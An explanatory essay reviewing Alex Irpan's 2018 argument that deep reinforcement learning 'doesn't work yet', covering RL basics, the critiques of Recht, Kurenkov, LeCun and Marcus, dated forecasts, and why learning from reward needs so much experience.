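# The 2018 case that deep reinforcement learning does not work, and how it has fared

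## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what had it achieved by 2018?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to choose the actions. The field took its present shape in 2013, when researchers at the London company DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Within four years, similar methods had beaten the best human players at Go and top professionals at a restricted form of the video game Dota 2. Meanwhile, practitioners were finding the methods slow and unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018),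 an essay by a robotics researcher at Google, is the best-known statement of this complaint.

### A pendulum, step by step

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a practice task from a non-profit that maintains RL test environments, is small enough to follow number by number. A simulated rod hangs from a fixed point and can swing all the way round; the task is to bring it upright and keep it there. At each time step the agent receives an observation of three numbers: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the rod's free end, and the speed at which the rod is turning. The agent then takes an action, here a single number, the torque (twisting force) to apply, anywhere from −2 to 2 newton metres. The simulator moves the rod accordingly and returns a reward:

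reward = −(angle² + 0.1 × turning speed² + 0.001 × torque²)

The angle is in radians from upright. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still with no torque on it. The reward per step is −9.87 for a rod hanging motionless at the bottom and −2.47 for one momentarily at rest at the horizontal. Researchers call this a shaped reward because it also rewards progress towards the goal. A sparse reward would be given only once the rod stood upright.

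An episode (or rollout) is one complete attempt at the task, here 200 steps from a random starting angle. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a rod that hung still throughout would score about −1,974. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks with no natural end.

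The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In deep RL, this rule is a neural network. For the pendulum, the network takes in three numbers and outputs a torque. Often the network instead outputs probabilities, such as the centre and width of a bell curve over torques, and the agent draws its action from them. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over random starts and random draws.

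The motor is too weak to lift the rod straight up from rest, so a good policy has to rock it back and forth to build up speed. On the first step from the bottom, full torque gives a reward of −9.874 and no torque gives −9.870, so an agent that considered only immediate reward would apply no torque. The agent has to learn that a slightly worse reward now leads to much better ones dozens of steps later.

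### Two families of method

Q-learning deals with this delay by estimating what each action is worth in the long run. Q(s, a) stands for the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values needs no separate policy: it takes the action with the highest one. The estimates come from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

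Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After each step, the algorithm compares the network's estimate of Q(s, a) with the right-hand side and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. Over many updates, the rewards at the top of the swing come to affect the estimated value of the first push. The maximum is easy to compute when there are only a few actions, so for the pendulum a designer would typically limit the torque to a few settings, such as −2, 0 and 2.

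An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would rarely learn about the others. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made their agent act at random, all of the time at first and 10% of the time after a million frames. They also used experience replay, in which the agent stores each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory and the network trains on random samples from it. Each step can then be used in many updates. Random sampling also breaks up runs of nearly identical screens and mixes old behaviour with new, which steadies training.

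The policy gradient works on the policy directly. The agent runs some episodes with a policy that has some randomness in it, and the algorithm then makes the actions of well-rewarded episodes more likely and those of badly rewarded ones less likely. Lazaridis, Fachantidis and Vlahavas (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic formula:

∇J = expected value of [ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

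J is the expected return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. The term ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, and Qπ, the expected return after the action under the current policy, sets the size and sign of the change. The simplest version replaces Qπ with the return the agent collected after the action, which is very noisy because a good action can precede a run of bad luck. In the pendulum task, rewards are also never positive, so the raw formula pushes down the probability of every action the agent tries, and pushes harder on the bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the return normally expected from that situation, so that better-than-usual actions get a positive push. In actor-critic methods, a second network learns to estimate values for this purpose.

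Policy-gradient methods are usually on-policy, meaning each update uses only data from the latest version of the policy. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use data from any point in training. According to *Part 2*, a chapter of OpenAI's 2018 course on deep RL, Q-learning can therefore learn from substantially less experience, but it is less stable because it trains the network to satisfy an equation and improves the agent's performance only indirectly.

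Both families, in the form described so far, are model-free, meaning that the agent learns from experience without predicting what its actions would lead to. Model-based methods use a model of the environment, a function that predicts the next state and reward. An agent with the pendulum's equations of motion could simulate a hundred sequences of torques, apply the first torque of the best one, and plan again. Sometimes the model is given, as with the rules of chess. Otherwise the agent has to learn it, and OpenAI warns that the policy may then exploit the model's errors and do well in the model but terribly in reality.

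Hyperparameters are settings that the designer chooses and training does not adjust, such as γ, the size of the network, or the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run: the initial weights, the rod's starting angles, and the exploratory actions. Ideally, two runs that differ only in seed would produce similar results.

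### Experience and computation

An agent is sample-efficient if it needs little experience of the task to reach a given level of performance, and compute-efficient if it needs little computation to reach that level, however much experience it uses. An agent can be one without the other. For example, one agent might master the pendulum in 50 episodes but spend a total of an hour computing between them, while another might need 5,000 episodes but finish within minutes in simulation. The second is better in simulation because it finishes sooner. On a physical pendulum with ten-second episodes, however, it would need about fourteen hours, plus the time to reset the rod after each attempt. Experience replay uses extra computation to learn more from each step.

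Sample efficiency therefore matters most where experience is slow or expensive to collect. A simulator can run thousands of times faster than real time, and on many machines at once, but a robot cannot, and its mistakes can cause damage.

### The contrast with supervised learning

Most of deep learning's successes before 2013 came from supervised learning, in which a network trains on a fixed set of examples with the correct answers attached, such as labeled photographs. An RL agent gets only a numerical reward instead of correct answers. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that this reward may be noisy, may be zero at most steps, and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

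The agent's behaviour also determines what data it gets. A pendulum policy that never brings the rod near the top gives the agent no experience of balancing it to learn from. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, when moving left in a game currently looks best, most of the data come from the left of the screen. If the agent's estimates change to favour moving right, the data shift to the right as well. They warned that such feedback loops can trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge.

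The same dependence gives RL its appeal. Stanford's deep RL course (2026) teaches that a network that imitates demonstrations cannot outperform the demonstrator and does not improve with practice. An RL agent can find behaviour that nobody has shown it. In games, it can also improve its own training data through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

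The two approaches can be combined. Pre-training is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained network to a particular purpose. Developers later used RL to fine-tune pre-trained language models, and one of the game programs of the 2010s had already used RL as a second stage of training.

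### The record by early 2018

The Atari agent was the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. It took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and put out one Q-value for each joystick action. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained it on seven games, using the same network design and hyperparameters for each. It beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The 2015 version covered 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that it outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of them and scored above 75% on more than half, on a human-normalised scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. The training method was the same for every game, but a network trained on one could not play another well, as *Learning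 to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, points out. Atari was a favourable setting because an emulator supplies practically unlimited play and the game's score serves as the reward.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The team first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved it with a policy gradient, through self-play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the end of the game. The improved network beat its supervised predecessor in more than 80% of games. Without any look-ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11%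 against Pachi. The full program added a search through possible continuations and beat the European champion 5–0. Later in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. RL was only partly responsible for this success. Within the search, the network trained on human games was better at suggesting moves than the RL network, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising moves. RL mainly contributed to the network that judged positions. Go also suited the method because a computer can simulate its exact rules and the result of a game is indisputable.

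AlphaZero learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play, training a separate copy for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The method is model-based, and like AlphaGo it had a perfect model because the rules of the game are known exactly. A search through possible moves finds better ones than the network would pick on its own, and the network is then trained to match the search's choices and predict who wins. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest. It also needed enormous computing power. Google used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the self-play games, and the full chess run took nine hours and 44 million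 games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

In 2017, a DeepMind team led by Nicolas Heess used deep reinforcement learning outside board games, teaching simulated bodies to run and clear obstacles. According to Irpan, the training took 64 parallel workers more than 100 hours. This was feasible because a physics simulator could generate experience on demand and provide the exact position of every joint.

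In August 2017 a bot from OpenAI beat leading professionals at one-against-one Dota 2, a fantasy battle game normally played by teams of five. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) says the bot learned from scratch by self-play, with no human games to imitate and no tree search. *More on Dota 2* (2017), also from OpenAI, adds that within a month the system went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating the top professionals. Self-play helped here too, and so did a much-reduced game. Irpan noted that the bot played only the early phase, that both sides always used the same character, and that its designers had fixed in advance which items it would buy. Rewards could also come quickly, for each monster killed and each blow landed, so the agent did not have to wait until the end of a match to learn whether a move had been good.

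## What did the critics claim, and how much of it was a prediction?

Irpan's essay appeared in February 2018, when deep RL had a handful of famous successes and a great deal of publicity. He worked on RL himself and wanted more people to join the field, but with realistic expectations. He recalled once saying on Facebook that whenever people ask him whether RL can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and that he thinks this is right "at least 70% of the time". The figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement. He was criticising how RL with deep networks behaved in practice and was not confident that his complaints applied to simpler forms of RL.

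### Irpan's argument

Irpan began with sample inefficiency. The best Atari agent he discussed needed about 83 hours of play to match people on the median game, while most people pick up such a game within minutes. He accepted that this hardly matters where experience is easy to generate, but in most real-world settings it is hard to generate.

Irpan also complained that other methods often beat deep RL. Planning programs could control simulated robots in near real time, on 2012 hardware, with no training. A standard tree search that used the Atari emulator as its model easily outscored DQN. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, because the planners had a perfect model and the RL agents had none, but he said that someone who just wants a working solution may not care. He attributed the weakness to deep RL's generality, since a method that assumes nothing about a problem has to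 learn from experience what a designer could have written into the program.

Irpan separately complained that RL needs a reward function that captures exactly what the designer wants, and that such a function is hard to write. A sparse reward often gives the agent too little to learn from, while a shaped reward can teach it the wrong thing. In one block-stacking experiment, the reward for lifting a block depended on the height of its bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it.

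Even with a good reward, an agent can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that is better than any small variation on it but far from the best. Irpan thought this was much more common than reward hacking. His example was a simulated two-legged runner that was rewarded for forward speed and learned to move on its back. He guessed that falling forward had at first earned more reward than standing still, so the agent learned to do it consistently. It then learned that one hard push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once it flipped every time, moving along upside down was easier to discover than getting up and running. An agent needs to explore enough to avoid settling on a poor policy, but too much exploration produces useless data.

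A policy that does well may not work outside the environment it trained in. Irpan cited agents that learned to play laser tag against each other and then did badly against opponents from a run with a different random seed. Irpan also saw nothing yet for control comparable to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in computer vision. Developers could reuse networks trained on ImageNet for many other tasks.

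Irpan's last complaint was instability. On the pendulum task, three of his ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Instability slows research, because a bad result may come from a bug, poor hyperparameters or bad luck. Irpan quoted Andrej Karpathy, who wrote while at OpenAI that RL "must be forced to work", whereas supervised learning usually gives some sensible result even when the programmer makes mistakes. Karpathy had recently needed about six weeks to get a policy-gradient program to work half the time on a set of RL problems. He added that better network designs from image recognition would not help much, because the bottleneck was working out which actions had earned the reward.

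### Where he thought it worked, and how it might improve

Irpan found few practical uses of deep RL. The best he could name were two Google projects, one to reduce the power consumption of data centres and one to design neural networks automatically. From the successes he drew up a list of helpful conditions, none of them strictly necessary:

- The agent can generate almost unlimited experience.
- The designers have simplified the problem.
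- The agent can learn through self-play.
- The reward is clear, learnable and hard to game, such as a win or a loss.
- If the reward has to be shaped, it comes often and soon after the action that earned it.

The network-design project combined these conditions. Its reward was each finished network's accuracy on examples held back from training, which was also what the designers cared about. The agent could learn even from a rise in accuracy from 70% to 71%. It produced designs as good as the best then known after about 12,800 trial networks, which is a small number by RL standards.

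Irpan then listed nine ways in which the situation might improve:

- A local optimum may be good enough, provided it beats the human baseline.
- Faster hardware makes wasted experience matter less.
- Extra learning signals, such as side tasks, can make up for sparse rewards.
- A learned world model lets an agent practise on imagined experience.
- RL can serve only as the fine-tuning step, after a faster method has done the early learning.
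- A program can learn the reward from human demonstrations or ratings.
- Transfer from earlier tasks can speed up the learning of new ones.
- Good priors, meaning built-in expectations about real-world tasks, can shorten learning.
- Harder and more varied environments stop a policy from overfitting to any one of them.

He doubted that hardware would fix everything, and he thought good world models were hard to learn. He was more confident that transfer would help once agents could learn individual tasks reliably. He ends the essay by saying that if someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he would still say no, but would tell them to ask again in a few years.

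### Critics who went further

Ben Recht, who studies optimization and control at Berkeley, questioned the methods themselves. In January 2018 he began *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a series of fourteen blog posts. But in the opening post, *Make It Happen* (2018), he called choosing actions the hardest kind of machine learning and potentially the most valuable, and said he wanted more people to work on it.

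Recht's *The Policy of Truth* (2018) calls the policy gradient "nothing more than random search" disguised by mathematics. The method learns only from how random variations score, and never uses the equations that connect actions to results. Recht found it shocking that researchers had not ruled the method out in 1993.

Recht tested model-free methods on very simple problems because he reasoned that an algorithm that works badly on linear problems will also work badly on complicated ones. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey based on his blog series, Recht (2018) used the task of pushing a mass to a target point with little force. Ten time steps of data were enough to estimate the equations of motion to three digits, and a controller designed from that estimate was nearly optimal. The policy gradient needed thousands of times as much data, and Recht could not get it to converge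 without two standard refinements. A model-free relative of Q-learning also needed only ten steps, but it did worse than random search on a simulated cooling task.

These tests favour model fitting because the true system and the fitted model were both linear. They are good evidence against the policy gradient as a general-purpose controller, but weaker evidence that model fitting would keep its lead where nobody knows the form of the equations. Recht did point to simulated humanoids, for which planning with an inaccurate model gave better-looking movement than popular RL methods. After seeing simple random search give erratic results too, he also drew the sweeping conclusion that high variability would be a symptom of all model-free methods.

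Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, objected to training agents from scratch. In his 2018 essay for The Gradient, *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, he asks the reader to imagine learning a board game from a friend who explains which moves are legal but not what they mean or how to score. After many thousands of games, the player just manages to win. Kurenkov called this "pure RL", in which the agent has no prior experience or instruction, only a reward. He counted AlphaZero as an example even though it knew the rules. He argued that Go is about the hardest of the easy problems, since nothing in it is hidden or random.

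Kurenkov granted that pure RL was useful for narrow tasks, including some complex video games. He thought driving or conversation might require something more, such as demonstrations, instructions or experience of related tasks. He said learning from scratch was, by definition, just about the least sample-efficient approach possible. An agent with useful prior knowledge should need less experience than one without it. But that doesn't tell us how much experience an agent needs when it starts from scratch, so learning this way could still become fast enough for many purposes.

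Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had made a related point at a 2016 conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports that he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake is unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, while supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. He gave RL only a small role because raw data contain far more to learn from than labels or rewards do. For example, a video supplies a new right answer with every frame that a network tries to predict, while a game of Go supplies only one win or loss.

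Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, doubted that this larger part would be enough. In *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning as a whole, including its need for data and its poor transfer, and used deep RL as one of his examples. In his view, the Atari agent that dug a tunnel in Breakout had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, because small changes to the screen defeated a successor. He traced many of these limits to the way networks handle cases close to their training data but fail on cases further from it. In a 1997 experiment, he had trained small networks to copy even numbers, and they failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example.

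LeCun's remedy was more prediction from raw data. Marcus replied that such systems would still need a lot of data and be poor at open-ended inference. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many and combine it with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit variables and rules.

### Descriptions, forecasts and limits in principle

Some of these claims describe deep RL as it stood in 2018, some forecast what would happen by a certain time, and others say what a method can never do well. Each kind needs different evidence. Later progress can make a description out of date without showing that it was wrong when written. A forecast can turn out to be wrong when its date arrives. One good counterexample can refute a claimed limit, but only if it uses the method the critic had in mind.

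Nearly all of Irpan's complaints are descriptions rather than predictions, and so is Karpathy's remark. Irpan said that many of the problems felt fundamentally difficult, but he also wrote that he saw no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time. He came closest to a forecast when he doubted that anyone would soon find an exploration method that worked everywhere, but he did not say how soon.

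Recht's claim about variability in model-free methods and Kurenkov's claim about learning from scratch are both about limits. LeCun's analogy also implies a limit, because a reward carries little information however fast computers become. Marcus made more than one kind of claim. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe deep learning as it was then, but he also concluded that it would need other techniques to reach human-like general intelligence. He wrote that the field might be approaching a wall, without giving a date.

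The phrase "would stay inefficient" therefore describes Recht's view of the policy gradient and Kurenkov's view of pure RL. It also describes LeCun's view, if it refers to learning from reward alone. It misrepresents Irpan's view, because he put "yet" in his title and listed nine ways deep RL might overcome its problems.

### Forecasts with dates

None of these critics attached a year to a prediction. The best source of dated forecasts is a survey of the wider field, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences responded, 21% of those contacted. The survey covered 32 milestones, and a random subset of respondents was asked about each one. The median for a milestone is the point at which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of success.

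One milestone directly concerned sample efficiency. It required a system to "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" with "only 20 minutes of training play time" and "no game specific knowledge". The median forecast was 6.6 years, or about the start of 2023. According to the survey question, DQN had used hundreds of hours of play. Another milestone required a robot with "a bipedal robot body" to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The median forecast for that was 11.8 years, or early 2028.

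The table gives these and other forecasts from Grace and colleagues that bear on the complaints, with the medians converted to dates.

| Milestone | Median, in years from mid-2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 5.6 | About the start of 2022 |
| Beat the best players at the strategy game StarCraft 2 | 6 | Mid-2022 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 | About the start of 2023 |
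| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 8.4 | Late 2024 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | Early 2025 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | Early 2028 |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game after under 10 minutes of play | 12.4 | Late 2028 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | About the start of 2034 |

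The respondents expected AI to become skilled well before it learned efficiently. They predicted six years for StarCraft with no limit on practice, but almost eighteen for Go with a human amount of practice, even though AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol. By the survey's rough figures, AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

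What counts as success depends on each milestone's wording. The running milestone doesn't require RL or any other learning, so a robot with hand-designed controls could meet it. The milestone for a randomly chosen game explicitly allows training on other games. The dates are also uncertain, because some of these questions went to only about 30 people and respondents gave different answers when the researchers asked for a year instead of a probability. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports a late-2019 follow-up survey in which the forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier.

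### An early rebuttal

Irpan had suggested asking again in a few years. In 2020, Chen Tessler of the Technion, a university in Israel, responded with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, in which he credited the field with "tackling most of the problems raised by Alex". He cited new methods that used less experience, learned from stored data, learned from human preferences or escaped poor local optima, as well as agents that coped with unfamiliar conditions. His main example was OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

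A few years earlier, some seeds had succeeded while many failed completely. Tessler said that deep RL "works" once this is no longer a major problem, and he thought better algorithms and massively parallel training had achieved that. Parallelism shortens training time but does not reduce the experience an agent needs. One of the two papers he cited on learning from preferences dates from 2017, and Irpan had already listed it among possible solutions. Tessler also did not reply to the complaint that planning and classical control often do better.

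Parts of Tessler's own post support Irpan. Tessler showed that the usual discount factor of 0.99 worked well for one simulated robot but hurt performance on another. Earlier work had reported that one algorithm failed completely on a simulated humanoid, but after a little tuning it came close to the best known results. He concluded that it was unclear how much of the field's progress came from new algorithms and how much from more careful tuning. His evidence is strongest on stability in simulated control tasks, his main area of research, and weaker on the other complaints.

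### What would count as overcoming a complaint

Irpan had granted that deep RL could work when experience was easy to simulate, the task was simplified and the score was clear, so more successes under those conditions would be weak evidence that the critics' complaints had been overcome. A complaint has to stop being true where those advantages are missing, on the measure that the critic used. Sample efficiency is measured by how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation, and stability by the share of runs that succeed, not the score of the best one. Overfitting is measured by performance in situations that were absent from training, and reward design by whether an agent with a high score does what its designers wanted. Comparisons with other methods have to use the best available alternative, not an older RL agent.

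Whether an improvement counts against the critics also depends on its source. If an agent learned a task quickly because it had already learned from human text or demonstrations, Irpan's complaint about slow learning would no longer hold for that task. But Kurenkov and LeCun could count the result in their favour, since the agent did not learn from reward alone.

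## Why does learning from reward take so much experience?

An agent that learns only from reward has to come across some reward before it can improve, and then has to work out which of its actions led to that reward. It also starts without the knowledge that people bring to a new task. Each of these problems slows learning, and solving one may not help with the others.

### Finding any reward

Suppose a combination lock opens only after ten left-or-right choices in the one correct order, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. Random play succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. With 20 choices, it succeeds about once in a million. Until the first success, every episode has a return of 0. The policy gradient multiplies each action's update by the return, so the weights do not change, and Q-learning gets no information about which actions are better.

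A better algorithm cannot do much about this. Even an agent that never repeated a failed sequence would need about 512 episodes on average. More generally, *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm, there is a task with A actions and T steps that takes it about Aᵀ/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy.

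The same problem appears in recent theory about language models. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified model that receives a reward only for the final outcome of a multi-step task. If the task is long and the model starts by acting almost at random, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, even when the model earns some reward.

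Now suppose that each correct choice on the lock earns a reward of 1 and the first wrong choice ends the episode. An agent that repeats rewarded choices and switches unrewarded ones will make at most one mistake at each position. It opens the ten-choice lock by its 11th episode and the 20-choice lock by its 21st. Each extra choice now adds at most one episode, whereas before it doubled the search. But to set these rewards, the designer had to know the combination, or at least recognise progress towards it.

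If a reward for progress measures progress imperfectly, the agent may settle for collecting that reward without completing the task. A standard simulated humanoid, for instance, earns 5 points for every time step in which it does not fall over, so it can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that this bonus led their method to policies that stood still, so they removed it during training. Another team had measured how fast agents learned the task using a threshold of 2,500 points, which a humanoid could pass by standing still.

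One kind of shaping does not change which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), such as the number of correct choices so far, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting situation, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses this result, which dates from 1999. The designer still has to find a Φ that guides the agent to the best policy.

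Exploration can also fail when rewards are frequent. In one of Irpan's failed runs, an agent was supposed to move a simulated two-part arm to a target. The agent's initial random weights happened to produce nearly full force at each joint, so the arm spun at high speed. Stopping it would have taken several unusual actions in a row, and the agent never tried that sequence.

### Working out which action earned the reward

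Once rewards do arrive, the algorithm has to divide the credit among the actions that came before them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The usual policy-gradient estimate, with a baseline, is:

ĝ = average over episodes of [ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Rₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely. Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. It leaves out earlier rewards because the action could not have affected them. The baseline b(sₜ) is the total reward normally expected from that situation onward. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. The probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1, so a bonus given equally to every action cancels out on average.

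Even when reward is not rare, it can be a noisy measure of any one action. Suppose that an episode has 100 two-way choices, that each right choice is worth one point, and that the agent sees only the total at the end. Random play scores about 50, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while any one choice changes the total by only one point. After an episode that scores 56, the agent becomes more likely to repeat all 100 of its actions, including the 44 wrong ones. It needs about 400 episodes before the effect of one particular choice is twice its standard error. With ten choices, it would need about 36. If the agent saw each point immediately, one episode would be enough.

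This is a much milder problem than the lock, because the same 400 episodes provide evidence about all 100 choices, and the experience needed grows roughly in proportion to episode length. Real tasks are usually harder than the example because an early action also changes which situations come later. Schulman and colleagues say the estimate gets noisier over long horizons because of this mixing of past and future effects.

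The value network of an actor-critic method can remove much of this noise. In the example, a perfect network would predict half a point for each remaining choice. Its forecast would rise by half a point after a right choice and fall by half a point after a wrong one, so the algorithm could credit each choice immediately. In practice, the network learns its forecasts from the same noisy returns, and while they are wrong they push the policy in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias more harmful than noise, because more data averages out noise but may not correct a bias.

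Generalised advantage estimation lets the designer choose how much to rely on forecasts of reward and how much on the actual returns. It also uses the discount factor, γ, to reduce noise. With γ at 0.99, the estimate gives little weight to effects more than about 100 steps away, which helps unless the action's benefits come later than that. With these refinements, simulated two-legged robots still needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time to learn their tasks.

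Besides long episodes, noise can come from making many choices at once, as when a robot moves one joint well and another badly in the same step. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) reports faster learning with a baseline that takes account of the action as well as the situation. Q-learning has a different difficulty, because each estimate relies on the next and errors can build up along the chain. Adding up the actual rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate shortens the chain. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that long tasks can be hard even with perfect values, because the policy still has to learn which action is best in each situation, and the mapping from situations to actions can become more complicated as the task gets longer. For this problem, it suggests using one policy to choose subgoals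 and another to choose the actions that reach them.

Another option is to use a better measure of credit. A Q-value reflects which actions tend to go with good outcomes. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is therefore fairly easy to learn but brittle when the environment changes. A measure of what each action caused would be more robust but much harder to learn from experience.

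### What the gradient is worth

Recht had called the policy gradient a disguised form of random search. With Mania and Guy, he tested whether plain random search would do as well. They used linear policies, which computed each action by multiplying the robot's current state by a matrix, with no neural network. The algorithm drew random changes to the matrix, ran one episode with each change added and another with it subtracted, and compared the two returns. It then moved the matrix along each change in proportion to the difference. It never calculated how the matrix's entries affected the actions. The team also rescaled the updates by the spread of the returns, rescaled the state measurements, and discarded the least promising changes.

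The table shows the average number of episodes that this method and TRPO needed to reach set scores on four simulated robots. TRPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy.

| Robot | Random search | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, flat plane) | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d (two legs, flat plane) | 24,000 | 14,250 |
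| Ant (four legs) | 20,800 | 73,500 |

Random search did slightly better than Soft Actor-Critic, a newer method that reuses old data, on Hopper and Walker2d. It did worse on Ant and much worse on HalfCheetah, where it scored about 5,000 points to Soft Actor-Critic's 11,500. It used at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competing method. These comparisons are rough because Mania and colleagues took the competing scores from other papers and tuned their own method on the same three random seeds they reported. Over 100 seeds, their method failed on most Walker2d runs.

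Even so, the result is awkward for deep RL because, on these benchmarks, knowing how each weight affects each action did not reliably reduce the experience needed, and a neural network was unnecessary. Learning from reward still took a lot of experience, though, including 142,600 episodes for the humanoid.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, explained when each approach should work better. Random search varies the d weights of the policy, while the policy gradient varies the p components of the action at each of H steps. Their upper limits on the number of samples are proportional to d²/ε³ for random search and p²H⁴/ε⁴ for the policy gradient, where a smaller ε means a more exact solution. Doubling the number of weights quadruples only the limit for random search, while doubling the episode length multiplies only the limit for the policy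 gradient by 16. Small linear policies and episodes of 1,000 steps therefore suit random search. Exploring over actions did better in an image-classification test with a large network and only one decision per episode. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) makes the same point with a task where random actions meant searching 6,000 dimensions, while random search over the policy covered 17.

A method similar to random search has worked on a language model with billions of weights, where by this reasoning random search should be hopeless. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method, called evolution strategies, with only 30 randomly altered copies of the model per update. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model from 10% to 60.5%. The best result with GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score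 of several answers to the same question, was 32.5%.

The probable explanation is that the models had already learned most of what they needed in pre-training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly changed the weights of trained models and found that the share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size. In untrained networks, such changes were extremely rare. With models of up to 8 billion weights, they made thousands of randomly changed copies, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. This mostly matched or beat the standard methods for the same training computation, though some of the gain came from better formatting of answers, not better reasoning.

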